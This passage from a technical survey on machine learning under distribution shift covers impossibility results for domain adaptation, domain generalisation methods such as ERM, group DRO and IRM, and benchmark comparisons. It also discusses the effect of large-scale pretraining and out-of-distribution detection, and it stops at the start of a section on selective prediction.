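Real training and deployment inputs overlap, unlike those in these examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) examined a case with substantial overlap. Every input is at least half as common in training as in deployment, the divergence is zero, and the deployment inputs all have the same label. A single labelled deployment example would be enough to determine whether that label is 0 or 1.

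Without one, a learner needs a great deal of data. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can reliably succeed if its training and deployment examples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, |X| is 2¹⁰⁰. With ε and δ both at 10%, the learner needs about 870 trillion examples.

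To see where the square root comes from, suppose that training inputs come evenly from all of X, half of which has the label 1, and that deployment inputs come from only one half. A learner can tell which half from an input that appears in both samples. Such an overlap becomes likely only when the samples contain roughly √|X| inputs, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

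The theorem allows labels with no pattern, so similar images can have unrelated labels. Limiting how abruptly the label can change between similar inputs helps, but the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of measurements per input.

Ben-David and Urner also give a more encouraging result for cases where some model in a limited class separates the two labels with a clear margin. Most of the examples can then be unlabelled deployment data, which are often easy to collect. Their method divides the input space into small boxes, discards training examples from boxes that contain no deployment input, and trains on the rest. The number of labelled examples it needs does not depend on the size of the input space.

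### Learning from several hospitals

Developers often have no data from the place where a model will be used, but have data from several similar places. Learning from these is called domain generalisation. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) asked how much a specialised method could improve on ordinary training (ERM) with the pooled data.

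They treat the training hospitals as random draws from a larger population of hospitals and judge a model by its average error over that population. Its excess risk is how much worse it does than the best model in its class. With n hospitals and m photographs from each, and assuming only covariate shift, the excess risk of ERM shrinks at least as fast as

1/√(mn) + 1/√n

for typical classes of models. The number of hospitals matters far more than the total number of photographs. With 50,000 photographs from five hospitals the expression is 0.45, but with the same number from 500 hospitals it is 0.05. (These are not error rates, because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on the class of models.)

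Gouk and colleagues then prove that for the hardest problems, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. They reach similar conclusions when the hospitals' distributions are within a fixed distance of each other, and when every hospital can produce the same photographs but with somewhat different frequencies. In the last case, a lot of data from one hospital can be enough.

The experimental evidence is consistent with this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared empirical risk minimization (ERM) with eight popular alternatives under identical conditions and found that ERM did at least as well as the alternatives.

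A worst-case result leaves room for better methods on particular problems. For example, rotating a molecule does not change what it is, and models that ignore rotation treat differently rotated data as the same. Using such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of domains needed. But the theorem assumes that new hospitals come from the same population as the training hospitals. It does not cover changes unlike anything in that population, such as a new kind of scanner, and these could be worse.

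### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

In the impossibility proofs, someone chooses the labels to defeat the learner, but a related ambiguity arises in practice without an opponent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure **underspecified** if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the developers get then depends on arbitrary details.

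One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with less than 5% with the second. The equations are correct in both cases, and more precise early counts would not, in practice, show which pair is right.

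To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. On ordinary test images, the models' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which models would do better on pixelated ones.

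Still, all 50 models shared most of the 56-point drop, so underspecification accounts for only a small part of it. The standard deviation was also much smaller for some other changes, at 0.3 points for altered brightness and 0.2 for the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a model for diabetic retinopathy. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference. Two versions had almost equally reliable confidence on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their confidence differed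 clearly on the fifth.

This problem may be easier to fix than a large λ, which means that no model in the class works well in both places, so better selection cannot help. When many models tie on ordinary accuracy, one of them may be robust, and a test on the fifth camera could identify it without lowering that accuracy, provided someone thinks to run the test.

### What "no universal solution" means

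The general argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A training method turns examples into a model and has no other information about deployment.
2. Some possible deployment conditions agree on all the examples but require opposite answers for the same new inputs.
3. The method produces the same model whichever of these conditions will occur.
4. With two possible answers, the model's error rates on those inputs under two opposite conditions add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.
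5. Therefore, for every method, there is some possible change under which it fails.

Step 1 does not describe most real projects. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard methods, including empirical risk minimisation (ERM), take two inputs: the data and a chosen class of models. ERM provably does nearly as well as the best model in that class, given enough data from the same distribution. This guarantee is a good reason to prefer ERM to a method that maximises training error, even though the two have equal no-free-lunch averages. But the guarantee is only as useful as the chosen class, and the choice is an assumption about the problem.

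Most of the disagreement should be about step 2, because it depends on which changes count as possible. The step is true if any change is allowed. Concept shift is the simplest example, since no fixed model that uses only the photograph can be right both before and after a health ministry lowers its threshold for referral. But the step can be false if the list of possible changes is short. Robustness to five named scanners, for example, is an ordinary engineering goal that none of these theorems rules out.

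Step 3 fails once labelled examples from deployment are available, and in Ben-David and Urner's case a single example was enough. Step 4 assumes that the model must answer. A model that may decline can avoid the errors, but only by declining under both conditions, including the one in which its answer would have been right. There are also limits to how reliably a model can recognise when to decline.

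Every method fails under some change, but it does not follow that some change makes every method fail. In the example with twelve positions, a learner that always answers 1 is perfect under all ones, and one that always answers 0 is perfect under all zeros. No single learner can be guaranteed to do well under both.

### The objection that the world is structured

Real labels, however, are not arbitrary. People recognise a dog in a raincoat the first time they see one, and models trained on large datasets handle many inputs that nobody prepared them for. The theorems are consistent with this. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.

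In the small example at the start, the clinic could label all three unseen inputs correctly if it knew that the correct label either is always the same or depends on only one of the three features. Only eight of the 256 possible labellings of the eight inputs have this structure, and any two of them differ on at least four inputs. Since only three inputs are unseen, any two must differ on at least one of the five training examples, so those examples identify the correct labelling. Without assuming this structure, the clinic could do no better than 50% on average on the unseen inputs. If the assumption is wrong, for example because dark photographs of older patients are an exception, the training data may not show it.

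Wolpert concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who uses a learning method in the real world is implicitly making an assumption about the physical universe. This assumption is acceptable for most purposes. People use spam filters, for example, even though email might become random tomorrow.

Results from large models also show that broad improvement is possible. D'Amour and colleagues tested a bigger network pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the heavily pixelated images and 52.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 19.7% and 25.9% for ResNet-50. Extra training data of this kind leave fewer questions open, and they may teach a model regularities that also hold in new settings. The theorems still apply to the questions that remain open, but those may affect a much smaller share of the inputs people care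 about.

The objection therefore refutes the inference from these theorems that machine learning must fail outside its training data. It is less useful to someone who needs a guarantee, because knowing that the world is structured is not enough to identify which structure matters. In the dataset where most ill patients were photographed with camera A, "diseased retinas look like this" and "diseased retinas come from camera A" are both simple, regular rules, so a general preference for regularity gives no reason to pick one over the other. Choosing between them requires more information, such as an eye specialist's knowledge or a few labelled photographs of healthy patients taken with camera A.

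## Training methods and what each assumes about future conditions

When several rules fit the training data equally well, choosing one requires an assumption from outside the data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* makes this point about ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), as well. ERM assumes that new examples will come from the training distribution, while specialised methods assume that something else will stay constant. Developers cannot test either assumption in advance.

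### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means altering the training inputs while keeping their labels. A developer might randomly crop, mirror or recolour each retinal photograph each time the model trains on it, so that the model learns to give every version the same answer. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* describes this as removing features. A model trained on randomly recoloured photographs can't rely much on colour, which helps if colour was a shortcut but hurts if it was part of the evidence. The developer therefore has to know which alterations leave the correct answer unchanged. Rotating a retinal photograph does not affect the diagnosis, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. The developer also assumes that future changes will resemble the chosen alterations.

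Augmentation can greatly improve robustness. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment passes images through a second neural network with randomly distorted parameters. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the two together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the artificially damaged photographs of ImageNet-C by about 19%, even though neither method uses any of that benchmark's corruptions. They also cut the error rate by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The model still got 53.2% of the renditions wrong, compared with 8.0% of ordinary photographs in the same 200 categories.

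Training a model to withstand one kind of image damage can make it less robust to another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) examines adding random noise to the training images and adversarial training, which alters each image to fool the current model. Both methods made models more robust to every type of noise and to many types of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

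The proposed explanation treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency patterns carry edges and fine texture, and low-frequency patterns carry gradual changes in brightness. Random noise is relatively strong at high frequencies, so a model trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad patterns, which fog alters. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that adding random low-frequency disturbances to the training images did not fix this. The disturbances destroyed the images' natural statistics and even lowered performance in fog.

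*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, compares methods on several kinds of shift and finds that none helped on all of them. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, the methods made little difference when the change was in the camera or the year. In *ImageNet-D* (2024), which tests models on computer-generated pictures, augmentations that improved scores on ImageNet-C left scores on the new pictures about the same or lower. Noise augmentation is still a sensible choice for a developer who expects sensor noise but not fog.

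### Distributionally robust optimisation

A developer can also change what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest expected loss in a stated set 𝒬 of distributions:

min over models f of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(f(x), y)] ]

Here E_Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. This turns the worst-case standard of robustness into a training objective, and the result depends just as heavily on which distributions the set contains. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) points out that an unrestricted set makes the objective useless, because for any yes-or-no classifier some distribution makes every answer wrong.

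The usual practical version, group DRO, divides the training data into groups and lets 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore limits the loss on every mixture. Training gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently has high loss.

Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background, and ordinary models tend to do worst on the rare ones, such as landbirds over water. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods on versions of the data with and without a strong link between bird and background. With the link, worst-group accuracy was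 68% for ERM and 79% for group DRO. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 84% for ERM and 87% for group DRO, and both methods averaged 87% overall. Removing the link therefore raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 16 points, compared with a gain of 11 points from switching to group DRO on the biased data.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) assumes that the data in deployment will contain the same groups as the training data, in different proportions. This covers an increase in photographs of landbirds over water, but not photographs taken at night. The method also requires a group label for each training example, so somebody must already suspect that the background affects the model's predictions. In the medical dataset where most ill patients were photographed with camera A, group DRO could help if the developer had recorded which camera took each picture.

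### Invariant learning

Invariant learning is an attempt to find the reliable features without naming the unreliable ones. It uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Its model has two parts: Φ turns an input into features, and w turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the expected loss in environment e, the objective is

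min over Φ and w of the average of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

Invariant risk minimization adds a constraint to empirical risk minimization (ERM) that a single classifier w, applied to the learned features, must be optimal in every training environment. ColoredMNIST, for example, is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. Suppose colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one environment and 80% in another, while the digit's shape indicates the right label for 75% in both. ERM learns to use colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. The constraint rules colour out because the best confidence to place in it is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single w is optimal in both. Shape satisfies the constraint because it is equally reliable in both. If colour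 matches the label for only 10% of the images in deployment, a classifier that uses colour is right 10% of the time, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time.

IRM has a guarantee for linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. As Ahuja and colleagues state it, the guarantee requires more than twice as many training environments as the input has dimensions, so an input with 1,000 dimensions would require more than 2,000 hospitals. The environments must also satisfy a mild condition on their variety. If both requirements are met, the error of every solution stays within a fixed bound in all environments with the same invariant relation, however much the spurious features change.

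Classification is harder. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that IRM can fail in a linear model when there are too few environments relative to the number of spurious features. They also showed that with nonlinear models it can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, although IRM was meant to handle data that differ.

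Ahuja and colleagues give a case in which even infinitely many training environments are not enough for IRM. An object's label equals its shape, which is 0 or 1. The background is also 0 or 1 and usually matches the shape. The rule "answer 1 if 2 × shape + background is more than 1.5" is right for all four combinations, so it makes no errors in any training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint. But if the background later takes the value −1, the rule misclassifies objects with shape 1, because their total is only 1.

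Most datasets labelled by people have this structure, because shape alone determines the label. IRM improved on ERM by 50% on a version of ColoredMNIST with noisy labels, where colour held information that shape lacked, but did no better than ERM on a version where shape held all the information. Ahuja and colleagues repair some of these failures by also limiting how much information the features carry. However, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification if the invariant features can move outside the range of the training data.

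### Why a few different environments can be worth more than many similar ones

Zhou and colleagues make the role of the environments more precise. In their linear model, an input has d dimensions, k of which carry the invariant pattern, and γ measures how differently the spurious features behave from one environment to another. With E environments, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

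k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

Doubling the number of environments halves the amount of data required, and doubling their diversity, γ, cuts it to a quarter. If the spurious features follow the label in the same way in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data is enough. For example, a learner could not discover that the camera is irrelevant from ten hospitals that all use camera A for ill patients and camera B for healthy ones.

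The formula assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if d is 20 and k is 4. With fewer environments, success depends on the spurious features having some simpler structure.

The paper's other main result concerns computing time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, in which a manageable amount of data identifies the invariant feature. A program that tries every candidate would find it, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. Choosing 4 features out of 20 gives 4,845 possibilities, and choosing 20 out of 200 gives more than 10²⁷. Zhou and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can solve these problems if a certain search problem is hard. That problem is to find a hidden combination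 of a few measurements, among a great many, that predicts the answer.

Nobody has proved that a search problem with all the required properties exists. Zhou and colleagues assume that one does. They motivate this assumption with planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but do not claim that it follows from the supposed hardness of that problem. The result concerns worst cases, and the paper lists several kinds of structure that make the search easy. In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every candidate.

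On ColoredMNIST they compared IRM and ERM with a method that suppresses colour explicitly and with a model that received grey images.

| Accuracy on new data | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Colour suppressed in training | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |

The grey-image model, which used the knowledge that colour was the problem, beat IRM by 10 points with little data but by only 2 points with more. These figures do not demonstrate the hardness result, since the grey-image model received a different input, and with five runs per method some of IRM's lead over ERM may be chance. In a separate comparison, more diverse training environments raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM, so ERM with more diverse environments beat IRM with less diverse ones by 15 points.

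### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for learning from several domains, usually testing them with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, which runs such methods under the same conditions. Its first version covers nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, and seven image datasets, including PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, the researchers hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for every combination of algorithm and hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

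ERM averaged 67.0%. The best specialised method was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains and averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. ERM also beat the best previously published results on several datasets, which the paper attributes to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

The choice of settings also affected the results. The main figures use the settings that did best on held-out data from the training domains. On ColoredMNIST, these gave ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When the researchers chose settings using data from the hidden domain, ERM rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. IRM could evidently learn the more reliable rule, but only when its settings were chosen using data that a developer in this situation does not have.

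Work from 2025 and 2026 qualifies this conclusion. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS, ahead of IRM (81.1%) and CORAL (83.5%) but behind SAGM (86.4%), which looks for parameter values around which small changes barely affect the loss. A new causal method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gained 2 to 4 points on three datasets when the main network's parameters were frozen. After full training on one split of PACS, it scored 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM. The held-out domain was photographs, on which every method was already close to its ceiling, so the tie is weak evidence against the new method.

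The largest recent comparison covers data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video with sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and concluded that eight specialised methods offered only marginal improvements over ERM. This conclusion fits their results on recognising sentiment, where the best method led by one point. But it understates the gains on kitchen videos, where the best methods led by 4 to 6 points, and on diagnosing motor faults, where a method called MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. With several training domains, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM on every task and combination of signals.

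Choosing a specialised method is still risky. MBCD was the best method on kitchen videos with sound but the worst on motor faults, where it scored slightly below ERM. A motor-fault model trained on the target domain itself scored 99.9%, and even MOOSA closed less than a third of the gap to that score.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give a theoretical reason for the uneven record. To work in a new domain, a model's features must keep all the information about the invariant pattern, and a method that forces the features from a few training domains to look alike may discard some of it. Averaging several models tends to preserve more, and Vuong and colleagues note that averaging methods, unlike the older approaches, have beaten ERM by a large margin.

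### Large-scale pretraining and what fine-tuning removes

Pretraining supplies extra information as data. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from 400 million images to match each picture with its caption. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and selects the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) list a CLIP model with 63% accuracy on the photographs in ImageNet and 42% on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Models trained only on ImageNet score roughly 14% on the drawings, even when they score slightly higher than the CLIP model on the photographs.

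The variety of the data seems to matter more than the captions or the quantity. Fang and colleagues (2022) attributed CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, and found that the size of the dataset, the use of language and the training objective had little effect. Andreassen and colleagues found that a model pretrained on labelled images, without captions, had as much effective robustness (accuracy on new data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts) as zero-shot CLIP. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied quantity and diversity separately. They found that diversity determined whether models could handle new combinations of familiar concepts, and that more data alone did not have this effect.

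Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, or train it further on their own task, and this erodes the advantage. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, effective robustness rose at first and then faded, even though accuracy on both familiar and new data kept increasing. The models were losing their lead on new data over ordinary models that were equally accurate on familiar data. Adding a final layer trained on ImageNet to CLIP, without changing the rest of the model, removed its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set. None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved high effective robustness at high accuracy.

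Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy itself. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the DomainBed procedure on five of DomainBed's datasets, starting from CLIP. They divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning.

| Method | All test images | Well matched by CLIP | Poorly matched by CLIP |
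|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the training domains left CLIP 6 points worse on the hidden ones. Averaging weights is a partial remedy. In its simplest form, the developer saves the model's parameters θ at T points during fine-tuning and uses their mean:

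θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T) / T

A related technique mixes the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters:

θ_mix = (1 − α) × θ_pretrained + α × θ_fine-tuned

With α between 0 and 1, the result keeps part of what the model had learned before. CLIPood combines similar averaging with a penalty that keeps its outputs consistent with CLIP's text model. Both techniques assume that the pretrained features suit the new conditions. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors without searching for better ones, so ERM may trail partly because it was tuned less well. CLIPood's average is still 12.6 points above ERM's, whereas no specialised method in the original DomainBed results averaged more than one point above ERM.

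### Does scale widen the familiar range or improve behaviour outside it?

Some models pretrained on huge collections beat DeepAugment on ImageNet-R, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* notes that nobody could tell how many renditions those collections contained. The models may have learned something general about objects or may only have seen many drawings during pretraining.

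A 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues supports the more optimistic reading. They removed 8.3 million images from a training set of about 200 million, so that the remaining images were no more similar to the ImageNet-Sketch drawings than ImageNet's own images are. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. That is still about 30 points higher than expected for a model trained on ImageNet with similar ImageNet accuracy.

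But this procedure removed only close matches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore built a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches. They found that a training set the earlier study had pruned for six tests at once still contained at least 11 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on sets of the same size that included renditions.

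| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the original collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The ratio between the two accuracies was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap. This is strong evidence that scale helps largely by making more conditions familiar. However, the largest training set was small by commercial standards, so the pattern may not hold for models trained on far more images.

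Scale does improve accuracy somewhat outside the familiar range. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, evidently because something learned from the natural images carried over. Uselis and colleagues likewise found that CLIP did better than chance on new combinations of concepts, but was far from perfect.

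A model can still misclassify an image when its pretraining data included similar ones. Teterwak and colleagues found that a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. How well CLIP had matched the image to its label was a much better predictor, even after fine-tuning. The hardest cases were wildlife camera pictures that CLIP had matched poorly to their labels. CLIPood correctly identified 19.9% of the animals in these pictures, while a model trained partly on labelled pictures from the test cameras identified 83.2%.

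## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and holding back

No training method can prepare a model for every condition, but a model need not answer every input. A system can pass a case to a person, request a better photograph or stop the machine it controls. The retinal system in Thailand did something similar when it rejected dark and blurred images. Holding back works only if the system can identify which inputs it can handle before anyone knows the correct answers.

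### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), is the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer. If a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", the score is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 flags the picture.

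Other scores use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features z are from the nearest class:

s(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little.

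Researchers evaluate detectors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, usually with two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, as *OpenOOD* (2022) explains, is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

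When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as in screening for a rare disease. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR@95 of 10% flags 9 of them but also about 50 familiar inputs, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

Evaluators also have to decide which inputs a system should flag. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an ideal system flags inputs from new categories but accepts unusual-looking inputs from familiar ones. A classifier of cats and dogs should flag a fox, but not a cat in fog that it can still recognise.

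### How well the detectors work

Larger pretrained networks have much improved detection. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied a version of the Mahalanobis score that needs no class labels to the features of DINOv3, a family of image networks. The largest network they tested had an average AUROC of 0.99 on older benchmarks. On two harder ones, SSB-hard and NINCO, it reached 0.87 and 0.91, while the smallest network reached 0.71 and 0.70.

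These networks are pretrained on so many images that a category missing from the classifier's list may still have been among them. The advantage may therefore shrink on specialised material. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors on industrial images. Those built on CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, generally did worse than specialised methods at a simple task involving almonds.

Detection is hardest when new categories resemble old ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 categories. For example, ImageNet labels a photograph of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR@95 of at least 51%. The images are unusually difficult, since each had already misled the people who labelled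 ImageNet. With one leading classifier, the share of images wrongly accepted as familiar was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

Some published results also overstate how well a detector will work in use. Developers often tune detectors on examples from the same OOD dataset they later test on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this practice with tuning on other OOD datasets. When a detector that fits a weight to every feature was tuned on other datasets instead, its AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A score with nothing to tune reached 80.8% on CIFAR-100, so tuning had made the detector worse at recognising new kinds of data there. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not have this effect.

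Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because a classifier learns only what separates its categories. If an aeroplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs, a cat-dog classifier may label it with high confidence. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Conversely, a classifier can be uncertain about a photograph that contains two ImageNet objects, although nothing about the photograph is new.

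The objection is correct about what the scores measure, but a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, and Barkley and colleagues' results show that richer features help. Li and colleagues accept that scale helps but dispute that it is enough. They also found that one popular remedy, training a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers, lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed.

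### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any method could guarantee good detection. The paper extends their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Their learner receives labelled in-distribution (ID) examples and nothing else. If a share α of the inputs in use is OOD, a model h has the error

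R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable over a set of possible situations if one method gets arbitrarily close to the best model in its class, in every one of those situations, as the training examples increase.

This requires a single model to be as good as possible at both jobs at once:

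min R_α = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out, for every α

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for familiar inputs, and between 0.8 and 1.8 for unfamiliar ones. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything between 0.8 and 1 causes errors on 2% of all inputs, and flagging everything there causes errors on 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training data is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to determine which policy is better. The 2010 impossibility theorems for changed inputs use the same kind of argument.

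Familiar and unfamiliar inputs may not overlap at all. For example, no photograph of a fox is a photograph of a cat. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. This happens when the class of models has limited complexity, every input has some model in the class that would flag it, and there is no limit to how many inputs a model can accept. A finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar inputs could be in any of them.

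When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition because a camera can record only a finite number of different images. However, the guarantee offers little practical assurance because it concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit.

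The positive results depend on narrower assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single model can be nearly optimal on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. This is plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style, but much less plausible when they show a breed of dog missing from the list. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds a no-free-lunch theorem for detection and shows that in some settings detection is learnable only in a weaker sense, where no single number of examples is enough for every case. These results do not rule out building a good detector for a particular kind of unfamiliar input, such as foxes.

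### Answering only the surest cases

A system can also decline to answer whenever it is likely to be wrong, even when the input is familiar. This is called selective prediction, an idea that *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1957. The system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the average loss on those inputs, which here is the error rate.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports the errors of an image classifier on 10,000 test images, ranked by entropy. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several.

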